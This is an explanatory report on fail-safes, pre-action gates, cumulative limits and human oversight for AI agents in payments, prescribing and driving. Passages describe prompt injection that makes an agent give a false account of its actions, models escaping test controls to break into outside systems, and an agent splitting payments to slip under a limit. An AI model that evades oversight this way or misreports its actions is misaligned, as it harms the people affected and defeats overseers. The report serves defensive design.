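# Fail-safes and human oversight for AI agents in healthcare, transport and finance

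## AI agents, fail-safes and what oversight requires

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps by taking actions, such as sending a payment or steering a car, rather than only giving advice. Agents now renew prescriptions, drive taxis with nobody at the wheel and carry out bank transactions. Their mistakes can injure people or lose large sums, sometimes within seconds, so the organisations that run them rely on two kinds of protection, fail-safes and human oversight. Fail-safes are design features that bring a system to a condition of acceptable risk when something goes wrong. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, defines human oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system is running, to reduce risks sufficiently. Giving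 a person this job is easier than ensuring that their oversight affects what happens.

### From advice to action

According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a language model becomes an agent when it runs in a loop in which the system plans a step, acts with the tools it has, observes the result and starts again. Ordinary software around the model, which the paper calls the harness, converts the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. A designer can also use the harness to insert a checkpoint at which the agent must wait for approval. Self-driving cars run the same kind of loop, although they do only one job.

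AI agents take actions that advisory systems leave to people. When a patient's blood-pressure tablets are running out, an advisory program suggests a renewal for a doctor to approve or reject, while an agent sends the renewal to the pharmacy. A lane-departure warning alerts the driver, who does the steering, but a robotaxi steers itself. A bank's fraud model gives a clerk a risk score to consider for a transfer, while an agent blocks the transfer or allows it.

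When an AI system only gives advice, a person has a chance to catch a mistake before acting on it. An agent acts directly, so that chance is lost unless someone builds it in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), backed by more than 30 countries, says that agent failures are more dangerous than failures of systems that only produce text, mainly because people have fewer chances to intervene. It also found that AI systems had become more reliable over the previous year, but that no combination of methods yet gave the reliability that critical domains need.

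AI agents also change the overseer's task. Someone who supervises a conventional prediction system checks one output, such as a risk score. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), someone who supervises agents faces a stream of plans, tool choices, intermediate results and exchanges between software modules, which agents produce faster than anyone can meaningfully review. Checking only the final result is not enough, because an agent can delete a file halfway through a task and leave no trace of it in the closing summary.

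Clinicians make the same distinction between advising and acting. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 physicians and nurses in Germany and described the shift as "from assisting decisions to organising work". The interviewees hoped to do less routine paperwork and expected to check more work and handle more exceptions. They also expected to remain responsible for actions they had handed over to agents. These are largely expectations, since agents were still new to clinical work at the time.

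### Fail-safes and safe states

The vocabulary of fail-safes comes from engineering, where people use it loosely. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) reviewed the automotive literature, found conflicting meanings for the same terms, and proposed definitions that carry over well to other fields. A safe state is one in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. A system is fail-safe if, after a fault, it stops doing its job and moves to a well-defined condition that keeps it in a safe state. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, because stopping would itself be dangerous. Stolte and colleagues reserve that term for systems that keep their full performance. They call a system "fail-degraded" if it continues with reduced performance, such as a car engine that still runs but only at low speed.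 Other engineers also count reduced service as fail-operational, and this wider sense suits hospitals and banks, where it often matters most that some service continues.

Their example is a car with electronic steering and two motors on the steering rack. If motor A develops a fault, it drops to zero force. Motor A is then fail-safe because it has stopped working and does nothing harmful. Whether the steering as a whole is still safe depends on motor B. If B can supply all the force the car needs, the steering is fail-operational in the strict sense. If B can supply only part of that force, but enough to drive safely, the steering is degraded. If B supplies too little to drive safely, the car is unsafe, even though motor A failed as its designers intended.

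Each label holds only for stated faults, and a system is not fail-safe as a whole if even one combination of faults that the designers did not cover can make it unsafe. The definitions also assume that the system was specified properly and that some part of it then breaks. This second limit matters more for AI, because an agent can do harm while every part is working, by misreading a chart or mistaking one customer for another. No fault signal then triggers the fallback, so a rule, a second system or a person has to detect the error first.

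What counts as safe also depends on the situation. A robotaxi is usually in a safe state when stopped at the kerb, but not when stopped on a railway crossing. Even at the kerb, as Stolte and colleagues point out, other road users may have to adapt to it. Holding a suspicious payment protects most customers but harms one who must complete a house purchase by noon. For many drugs, holding a renewal until a doctor has reviewed it does no harm. Interrupting a patient's epilepsy medication is dangerous, so the service has to be fail-operational, perhaps by releasing a few days' supply while the doctor reads the file.

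### In, on and out of the loop

A human in the loop must approve an action before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can intervene. When the human is out of the loop, nobody approves or watches individual actions, and people instead set limits beforehand or examine records afterwards.

If the person overseeing an agent does nothing, the agent waits when that person is in the loop and proceeds when they are on the loop. Inattention therefore delays the agent in the first arrangement but permits errors in the second, which is why requiring approval looks like the stronger safeguard. It stays stronger only as long as the approver would sometimes refuse, because a person who approves everything out of habit is in effect no longer in the loop.

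### What makes oversight meaningful

Oversight is meaningful when the overseer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and does change it when needed. Two philosophical accounts develop this idea, one for the person on duty and the other for the whole system of people and machines.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

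- **Causal power.** The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that is not connected to anything is what they call a pseudo-option.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to see that a risk is present and which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control.** The person can choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that a normal mind wanders.
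- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk and has no stronger motive pulling the other way.

Competence is not on the list because Sterz and colleagues treat it as something that makes the conditions easier to meet. They regard effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough, which depends on the setting. They also argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. If that is right, an overseer who lacks one of them is both ineffective and not to blame for the failures they miss. Langer and colleagues adopted the same four conditions at Dagstuhl, where some of the same people took part.

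A little experimental evidence supports the link with responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal connection between themselves and the crash.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, approached the subject through the debate on autonomous weapons. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough for control, since that person may have too little information or influence only the unimportant parts of the process. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

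The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If the facts or reasons had been different, the system should have behaved differently, and in the right way. One illustration is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but researchers discovered that it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It failed the tracking condition despite its correct answers, because it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

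The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. This person need not be present when harm occurs. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

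On Sterz and colleagues' account, a clinician who has ten seconds to review each prescription renewal an agent proposes is not an effective overseer. The clinician has causal power if a refusal actually stops the prescription, but has little epistemic access. At an ordinary reading speed, ten seconds is enough for about forty words, which could cover the drug, the dose and a line of summary, but not last week's kidney results or the cardiologist's letter. Self-control is doubtful at 360 cases an hour, when nearly all of them are unremarkable. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even against other evidence, makes the clinician still more likely to approve. Intentions can also shift. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it. Ten seconds might be enough for a much narrower question, if the screen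 showed the one figure that matters and the clinician had to judge only that.

Tracking and tracing lead to a different assessment of the same case. Suppose the patient's kidneys began to fail last week. If the agent checks the new result and holds the renewal because doctors wrote a rule requiring it, the system tracks the doctors' reasons and the clinician's click adds nothing. If the agent ignores the result, the hurried click will probably not protect the patient, and tracking fails. Tracing may be satisfied even if the clinician knows little about the agent's weak points, because the medical director who set its limits may know them well and accept being answerable for them. The clinic could therefore meet both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions with an overseer who is useless by the standard of Sterz and colleagues.

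These positions conflict less than they seem to. Rules written in advance can apply human reasons to every case that somebody foresaw. A person on duty is needed for the cases that nobody foresaw, and can catch them only if the four conditions hold for that person at that moment. The tracking condition also does not settle whose reasons count, as its proponents concede, so a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends.

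The ten-second click is useless as a safeguard, and a clinic that counts it as one has less reason to pay for one that works. It also puts the clinician's name on the approval, so the clinician is likely to be blamed if a patient is harmed. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, published in The Straits Times, uses her phrase in arguing that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than no human control.

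### The time condition

Neither account lists time separately, though time pressure can defeat both knowledge and power. Sterz and colleagues observe that a few seconds' warning may leave a person without adequate understanding, and that an override available for a split second may be impossible to press. The requirement fits in one line:

*time to detect + time to decide + time for the intervention to act < time until harm*

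If an overseer needs more time to intervene than the agent's action takes to cause harm, the overseer cannot prevent the harm, however able and willing they are. Requiring approval in advance avoids this problem because the agent cannot act until the person has answered. It also delays the action, and the consequences of delay differ greatly between a trade, a car and a prescription.

An electronic exchange can execute an order within thousandths of a second, while a person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a light, so no one watching a screen can stop a single bad order. A person could approve each order in advance, but the price may move before they answer, which defeats the purpose of a fast trading strategy. The only protection at that speed is limits that software applies before the order leaves the firm. But if a faulty program keeps sending orders for several minutes, a person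 who can halt it can limit the total loss, though they can't prevent the first losses.

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres a second, so it would reach an obstacle 40 metres ahead in 2.9 seconds. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 14 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in one second at its original speed. (For speed *v* and braking rate *a*, this time is *v*/2*a*.) That leaves 1.9 seconds for detection and decision. An attentive driver can usually manage that, but a person in a remote centre with several cars on screen must first notice which one is in trouble. If the obstacle is 20 metres ahead, less than half a second remains. Approval in advance is then meaningless because the car keeps moving whether or not anyone answers, so the fallback has to be on board.

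With a 90-day prescription, the difficulty is detecting an error in time. Some errors, such as prescribing a drug to which the patient is allergic, can do harm within minutes of the first tablet. Many others, such as a slightly high dose, do harm over days or weeks. That leaves ample time for a doctor to intervene, since deciding takes minutes and reaching the pharmacy or the patient takes perhaps a day. But if nobody checks, the mistake may go unnoticed until the patient falls ill or the prescription is renewed three months later. Human review can work here, either before dispensing or in the first days afterwards, because a day's delay usually does little harm.

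When an AI agent's action cannot be undone, intervening afterwards has no effect, however quickly it happens. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises this objection to two familiar remedies, the emergency kill switch and the rollback, because reversal may be impossible when agents take consequential and irreversible actions.

### When the work outgrows the overseers

A reviewer can meet the time condition for one case but fail to meet it for thousands. Suppose that an agent proposes 3,000 renewals a day and a proper review takes three minutes. Reviewing them all would take 150 hours, or about nineteen full-time reviewers. A single reviewer doing it in a working day would have roughly ten seconds per case, and oversight would become a formality even if nobody intended it. If the agent's output doubled, the clinic would have to find another nineteen people or leave the single reviewer with about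 five seconds per case.

Reid and colleagues call this oversight saturation. They also describe oversight illegibility, a problem that more staff would not fix. When several agents hand work to one another, no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning, and a reviewer can read every entry without understanding what the system did. They suggest testing for this by giving reviewers finished cases and asking them to reconstruct what happened and where they could have intervened. The tasks that agents complete alone have grown rapidly longer since late 2024, at least in software, so reviewers may face cases with more and more steps, while their capacity for attention does not grow at a similar rate.

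*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the mismatch is worst where tasks are easy to perform but hard to verify. An agent can renew a prescription in moments, but confirming that the renewal was right requires reading the patient's record. The same work sees limits in using AI agents to monitor other agents, because the monitors are open to the same failures and spotting a problem does not by itself prevent it. Bengio and colleagues write that human oversight is essential in some safety-critical applications but often impractical, because decisions come too fast and people trust the system too much. Buyers also have a financial incentive to limit oversight, since the selling point of an agent is that it works without supervision.

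Little is known about how much a well-supported overseer could achieve under these conditions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reviews the literature and finds that most work on the subject is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, with little observation of people overseeing real systems at work. At Dagstuhl, Langer and colleagues listed how to implement human oversight of more autonomous agents among the questions still to be discussed.

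## Checking an agent's action before it takes effect

A pre-action gate is software that checks an agent's proposed action, such as a payment, against a set of rules before anything reaches the bank, the pharmacy or the market. Because the action waits for the check, the gate cannot react too late, as a person watching a running system can. The gate also settles ordinary cases in a fraction of a second, so people only have to review the doubtful ones.

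A rule enforced by a gate is more dependable than an instruction to the agent. A company can tell an agent in its prompt never to pay more than $10,000, but the model may misapply the instruction, or an attacker may hide a contrary one in an invoice. A gate in the payment software blocks any larger transfer regardless of the model's output. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), therefore advises organisations to use fixed system-level controls, especially for riskier actions. If an agent should not use a tool, the software should make that tool unavailable to it.

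### Singapore's framework for financial agents

Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) is a design for such a gate. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published it as a white paper on 3 July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, the eight companies that helped develop it were Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa.

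Institutions can adapt SAFR or ignore it. Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that it is not regulatory guidance or a statement of what supervisors expect, and that it does not anticipate future rules. However, MAS told parliament in August that agents fall under its broader guidelines on AI risk, which it was still finalising.

Under SAFR, every proposed action comes with a structured record called a governance envelope, which states what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes the four components that process this record. The agent identity component must match the agent to an entry in a register before anything else happens. The controls repository holds the institution's rules, which combine company policy, regulation, product rules and the user's mandate to the agent.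 The disposition engine applies the relevant rules and chooses an outcome, and the audit log records the decision in a form that reveals tampering.

The engine can execute the action, execute it and flag it for later review, hold it until a person decides, or reject it. SAFR calls these outcomes auto-execute, observe, escalate and deny. Flagging doesn't prevent a wrong payment, because the money has gone by the time anyone reviews it, but it can reveal patterns that help the institution correct its rules.

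*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) quotes the white paper in more detail, but was written on behalf of a company that sells software for recording agents' traffic. Five factors determine the outcome: how reversible the action is, how much money is at stake, how badly a customer could be harmed, how sensitive the matter is for regulators, and how unusual the action looks. Some rules have definite answers, such as whether a payment exceeds a limit. Others, such as whether the evidence for a payment is good enough, often yield only a probability.

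SAFR is also meant to improve how cases are passed to a person. According to Boksic, the white paper describes escalation today as an email alert or dashboard flag, with no deadline and no record for auditors. SAFR's log keeps the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and how long each stage took. Those timings could matter a good deal for oversight because they would show, for example, if a reviewer had approved a large transfer in four seconds.

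Fintech News Singapore describes two ways an institution can install the check. It can build the agent to produce the record before each action, or it can put a gateway in front of an existing agent to intercept its calls to other software. A gateway works without the agent's cooperation, but it checks only the calls that pass through it. If the agent also has a password that works directly on the payment system, it can bypass the gateway.

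SAFR is still at an early stage. *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS has released an open-source version for firms to experiment with. Rajah & Tann Asia describes uses in payments, wealth management and client work, but does not say how many bad actions the gates stopped or how many good ones they delayed.

### One payment agent at the gate

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent's mandate lets it pay approved invoices from one operating account, but a person must approve any single payment above $10,000.

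Suppose a company receives a $4,200 invoice from a timber merchant it has paid every month for three years. The agent matches the invoice to a purchase order and a delivery note and proposes the payment. The gate confirms the agent's identity, finds that the account and amount are within the mandate, finds nothing unusual about the payee, and executes the payment without involving a person. If the invoice were for $4,900, the gate might execute the payment and flag it so that an employee could ask about the increase the next day. If the agent tried to pay from the payroll account, the gate would reject the payment without asking a reviewer, because the mandate forbids it.

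The agent then proposes a $60,000 deposit on a machine, to a payee that someone added yesterday. The gate holds the payment because the amount is over the limit, the payee is new, and a bank transfer is hard to recover. The reviewer is useful here mainly for finding out what the gate cannot, for example by looking up the manufacturer's number independently and calling to ask whether the bank details are right. A reviewer who only rereads the agent's summary adds very little.

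Suppose the agent sends the same $60,000 as eight payments of $7,500. Each is below $10,000, so a gate that applies only the single-payment limit approves all eight. A rule about new payees might catch the first payment, but not if a fraudster had changed an established supplier's bank details. An agent may also split payments without a fraudster's involvement, if its large payments keep stalling and it finds that small ones go through.

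### Limits on the running total

The remedy is a second limit, on the total over a period:

*payments already approved in the period + new payment ≤ limit for the period*

Suppose the company allows $25,000 to any one payee in seven days without a person's approval. The first three payments bring the total to $22,500 and go through. The fourth would bring it to $30,000, so the gate holds it and every payment after it. The company may have lost $22,500 rather than $60,000. Without a cumulative limit, the loss depends on the agent's speed. An agent making one $10,000 payment a second would send out $36 million in an hour without breaking the rule.

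The gate has to reserve each payment's amount against the limit when it approves the payment. If it waits until the bank has settled the payment, and the eight payments arrive together, each is checked against a total of zero and all eight pass. The company's account also needs an overall limit, because a limit per payee fails if the money goes to eight different accounts, and a limit per agent fails if the company runs five agents. Someone could still take $22,500 every week, or $1.17 million a year, unless there is also a limit for a longer period.

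In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which made checks of this kind compulsory in the stock market. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers access to one. Before an order reaches the exchange, the broker's systems must block it if, when added to earlier orders, it would take the customer or the firm past a credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates or whose price or size is outside set limits. The broker generally has to control these checks itself. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send unchecked orders straight to the exchange under the broker's name, much as a bank customer might now give an AI agent their password.

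The SEC's market access rule leaves each firm to choose suitable thresholds, and a limit set ten times too high will stop few faulty orders. The checks also work only if every order passes through them. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital, whose software had flooded the market with faulty orders in 2012.

### Sorting actions by what could go wrong

Holding every action for human approval would be safe but would make the agent useless, so somebody has to decide which actions need approval. IMDA treats risk as a combination of how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. The harm depends partly on whether the agent can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can undo the change. An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled for the wrong day, but it cannot take back an email it sent to an outsider. Errors are more likely when the task is complex,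 the agent chooses its own steps, or it reads material from outside the organisation.

A simplified calculation shows how reversibility, value and uncertainty work together:

*expected loss = chance of error × amount × share that cannot be recovered*

Suppose that one routine invoice in a thousand is wrong, and that the furniture maker usually recovers half of a mistaken payment to a known supplier. The expected loss on the $4,200 invoice is $2.10, which is less than the cost of a manual check. For the $60,000 deposit, suppose a 2% chance of error and a recovery of only a tenth. The expected loss is $1,080, which easily justifies a phone call. The chance of error is the uncertain number here. A company can estimate it for payments it has made thousands of times, but not for a kind it has never made before, so novelty is a good reason to hold a payment.

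The software company Dayos, one of IMDA's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests in a similar way. It scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handled about 60% of requests, such as password resets, alone, and a reviewer audited a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnosed the problem and proposed a fix, which an engineer had to approve. The agent did not touch the remaining 10%, which included security changes. Dayos put access requests in the lowest tier because it considered them fully reversible. That is debatable, because a person whose access is withdrawn still knows what they have read.

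Broad categories also give awkward results. IMDA suggests human approval for irreversible actions, and its examples include payments and final decisions in high-risk fields such as healthcare. Taken literally, this would require a person to approve the $4,200 timber invoice. Elsewhere, the framework describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, which is closer to SAFR's approach of weighing several factors.

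Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on how the system is designed. If the furniture maker releases its approved payments at five o'clock instead of immediately, it has several hours to reverse an error made in the morning. Similarly, a doctor can cancel a prescription until the pharmacy hands over the tablets, but after that has to reach the patient.

The same sorting can be done for a prescription-renewal agent, although doctors would have to set the actual rules:

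| Outcome | Payment agent | Prescription-renewal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | $4,200 to a long-standing supplier, matching a purchase order | Unchanged dose of a blood-pressure drug, with normal recent tests |
| Execute and flag | $4,900 to the same supplier | The same renewal, requested ten days early |
| Hold for a person | $60,000 to a new payee | The same drug, after an abnormal kidney result |
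| Reject | Payment from the payroll account | An opioid, if the clinic has excluded opioids from the agent's mandate |

Medicine also needs cumulative limits. The usual adult maximum for paracetamol is 4 grams a day. One prescription for plain paracetamol and another for a tablet that combines it with codeine can each stay within that maximum but together reach 8 grams. A gate that checks each prescription separately approves both. The gate has to add up the paracetamol in everything the patient takes, including tablets bought without a prescription if they have been recorded.

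Finance and healthcare differ most in how much harm it does to hold an action. IMDA recommends that the system deny an action by default when the approval process breaks down, for instance because no supervisor is reachable. This default suits most payments, but a clinic needs a different one for renewing epilepsy medication. A moving car cannot wait for approval either, so software can reject a planned path only if another path is ready.

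### Permissions and short-lived credentials

Permissions limit what an agent can attempt before a gate checks any specific action. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the tools and data its task requires. The furniture maker's agent needs to read invoices and create payments from one account, but it does not need to add payees or edit their bank details. If it can't do either, fraud that relies on a new payee or altered bank details requires someone else to make that change.

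IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a person or department responsible for it, and that it never receive more authority than the person who delegated the task. Its credentials, the digital keys it uses to access other systems, should expire with the session or after a set time. A thief who finds a fifteen-minute key in a log file hours later cannot use it, whereas a permanent password would still work. Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, similarly argues in The Business Times' *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (2026) that users should never give an agent standing access to anything where it could do damage that it cannot undo.

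Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, combines these ideas in a payroll agent that IMDA describes. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential for that run only. The credential specifies which employee records the agent may use, the rates of compulsory contributions, the limits on expense claims, and a ceiling on the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. The agent works with reference codes and never receives the salaries or account numbers, which stay inside a protected area of the hardware. The hardware also checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it.

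The ceiling does not catch errors smaller than its margin. Suppose base salaries total $400,000 and the margin is 5%, which puts the ceiling at $420,000. If an extra zero turns a $5,000 salary into $50,000, the total rises to $445,000 and the transfer fails. If the agent instead pays the $5,000 salary twice, the total is only $405,000 and the transfer goes through. Catching that error requires a rule about individual salaries.

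### What US banks changed in autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, American banks restricted what AI agents could do, starting with their customers' agents and then their own. Some customers had given their banking passwords to AI assistants, and National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) points out that a bank's systems cannot tell such an agent from the customer. The agent therefore has all the customer's permissions, which violates the principle of least privilege.

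Between 13 and 20 October, several large institutions announced restrictions. JPMorgan Chase said it would not let outside agents act inside customer accounts, and Citigroup said such agents could not log in or make transactions. Both still allow limited, read-only access through approved data-sharing services. Charles Schwab said it was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents, including Meta's assistant Muse, to move clients' money, and was developing read-only connections for agents. Bank of America's chief executive said the bank was working with AI companies to make sure a human authorises money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

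Wells Fargo changed its terms so that customers use agents at their own risk, but it did not block the agents. The change shifts the loss to customers but does not make a loss less likely.

Read-only access is a blunt but effective way to prevent unwanted payments. It does not protect the data, since an agent that can read a year of transactions can also leak them. It is unclear how much harm the banks prevented, because the reports did not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses, according to IBTimes UK. The banks also had a commercial motive, since agents could move household savings from accounts paying about 0.1% into alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. National Law Review cites an estimate that this might cost banks $47 billion a year.

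The head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) also advised customers in November not to give agents their login details. MAS wants agents to use a supervised route instead. The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* describes MAS's planned "know your agent" protocol, through which a bank would learn whom an agent represents, what authority it has and how reliable it is. The bank could then open a dedicated channel for the agent with its own limits, whereas the American banks have mostly not let agents make payments.

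The banks' own agents came under scrutiny after OpenAI models escaped the controls on a cybersecurity test in July and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. No bank had suffered such an incident. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that several banks have since separated internal agents more firmly from critical systems. They have restricted the agents' credentials and kept passwords and activity records out of their reach, so that an agent cannot alter the evidence of what it did. Some also limit how long an agent may run and how much work it may do. These are also cumulative limits, and they cap the damage from errors that no rule covers.

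### Where gates fail

A gate can check only the information it receives. Suppose a fraudster breaks into the timber merchant's email and sends the usual $4,200 invoice with new bank details. If an employee has already added those details to the supplier's record, the amount, payee's name and purchase order all match, and the gate approves the payment. Similarly, a prescription renewal may pass every rule about dose and kidney function even though the patient has just become pregnant and the drug can harm the baby. If the pregnancy appears only in a scanned letter, a rule that reads the structured record will miss it.

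SAFR's envelope supplies some context because it includes the agent's reasons and evidence, but the agent writes the envelope. As Boksic notes, the white paper acknowledges that a skilled attacker who plants instructions in the agent's input can make the agent give a false but consistent account of what it did. A gate can check an action more reliably when it fetches the purchase order or laboratory result itself.

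Harm can also come from a series of actions that are each permitted. For example, an agent allowed to read customer files and send emails can leak data using only those two permissions. Visual Summary's *Runtime Governance for Agentic AI* uses the term "guardrail illusion" for reliance on filters that check single steps and miss the risk of the whole sequence. Errors also accumulate across steps. In an example from IMDA, an agent invents an inventory figure early in its task, which leads to later orders that each look reasonable but fill the warehouse with unneeded goods.

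Cumulative limits address harms that add up across actions. Other dangerous combinations need a gate that keeps a record of earlier actions. It could, for example, block emails to outsiders for the rest of any session in which the agent has opened a customer file. Designers have to think of each dangerous combination in advance, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of tools. With 20 tools there are 400 ordered pairs of steps and 8,000 sequences of three. Besanson (2026) proposes a system called SARC, which assigns each rule to a check before, during or after the action, or to a component that passes cases to people. A later check can cover more of the sequence, though some of the harm may already have happened.

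Stricter rules catch more of these cases but also hold more harmless actions. Suppose a company's agents propose 5,000 payments a day, five of which are wrong. The gate holds four of the wrong payments and 2% of the correct ones, about 100, so the reviewer receives 104 cases a day. At five minutes each, one person working seven and a half hours clears 90. The queue grows by 14 cases a day and reaches 280 after 20 working days, which is more than three days' work. Suppliers whose payments are held then wait three days for money they are owed, and someone in the company asks to raise the limits.

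Loosening the rules to halve false holds to 1% would cut the load to about 54 cases, which one reviewer can manage. But if the looser rules catch only three of the five wrong payments, one more bad payment gets through each day. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how large those payments are and how many the company can recover. The choice of how strict to make the rules probably affects more payments than anything the reviewer does, though the person who makes it may never review a case.

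False holds also make the reviewer's performance hard to judge. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, because a low rate may mean they approve everything out of habit. In this example, a perfect reviewer would reject only four of 104 cases, just under 4%, so it would take days to tell them apart from a careless reviewer who rejected none.

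## Switching to a safe state when the system fails

When a gate rejects a moving car's planned path, something else has to steer and brake immediately. Engineers therefore pair a capable controller with a simpler backup that takes over while it can still prevent an accident. They call this runtime assurance because it protects people while the system is running, instead of relying only on tests done beforehand.

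### A simple backup for a complex controller

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It pairs a complex controller that performs well but cannot be proved safe with a simpler backup that performs less well but that engineers can verify thoroughly. A monitor checks the system's state many times a second and switches to the backup when the complex controller is about to cause danger. This lets engineers use software they do not fully trust. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) points out that this matters more as controllers come to include machine learning.

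*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that stops fighter jets from flying into the ground. Its backup is a single fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The backup works without the pilot's help, which is essential when the pilot can't act. The US Air Force credits Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had passed out.

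Because the backup does the job less well, the monitor should switch as late as it safely can. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this limit by distinguishing admissible states, which satisfy every safety requirement, from recoverable states, which are the admissible states from which the backup could take over and keep the system safe from then on. Suppose a car is travelling at 72 km/h, 30 metres from a wall, and needs 40 metres to stop. Its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't recoverable because the car can't stop in time. The monitor therefore has to switch while the state is still recoverable, before anything has visibly gone wrong.

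### How early a car must switch

For a car that can only brake in a straight line, the edge of the recoverable set is a distance:

*switching distance = v × t + v² / 2a*

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes take effect, and *a* the braking rate. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car travels 10 metres before it starts to slow down and another 40 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore switch at least 50 metres before the obstacle. If it switches half a second late, 40 metres away, the car hits the obstacle at 36 km/h.

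The monitor also needs a margin, because it checks the car only at intervals. If it checks ten times a second, the car moves 2 metres between checks, so the monitor should switch at 52 metres. The same formula can set a speed limit. If a bend, for example, limits the car's view to 45 metres, the car must slow to about 68 km/h to stay in the recoverable set.

On a wet road the braking rate might fall to 2.5 metres per second squared, and the switching distance would grow to 90 metres. A monitor that assumed a dry road would then switch 40 metres too late. Designers can always assume the worst road, but the car will then brake for many obstacles it could have handled normally, and a driver behind may run into it. Computing the recoverable set exactly is also hard for complicated machines. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026), a common shortcut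 is to approximate the set with a fixed ellipsoid, which the software can check with little computation but which leaves out some safe states.

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) removed the need to prove the backup controller safe in advance, so designers can use one that is too complex to verify. Their system checks proposed commands while it runs and always keeps a plan that has passed the check. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16s, and the aircraft provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

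Simplex guarantees safety only if the system starts in a recoverable state and, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes, the backup and the monitor both run correctly. The monitor also needs the right information. A 50-metre switching distance is useless if the sensors miss the obstacle or the software classifies it as harmless.

### The minimal risk condition

SAE International, which publishes the standard vocabulary for driving automation, calls the safe state of an automated car its minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not finish its trip. Some partly automated cars alert the driver to take over when something fails. A robotaxi has no driver, so it must reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

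Stopping in the lane is quick and needs little more than brakes, but another vehicle may hit the stopped car. Pulling over is usually safer, but the car may need 15 seconds or more to find a gap, change lanes and stop. It has to sense its surroundings, steer and brake throughout, even though part of it has already failed. To be fail-safe as a whole, the car therefore needs equipment that is fail-operational for at least as long as the manoeuvre takes.

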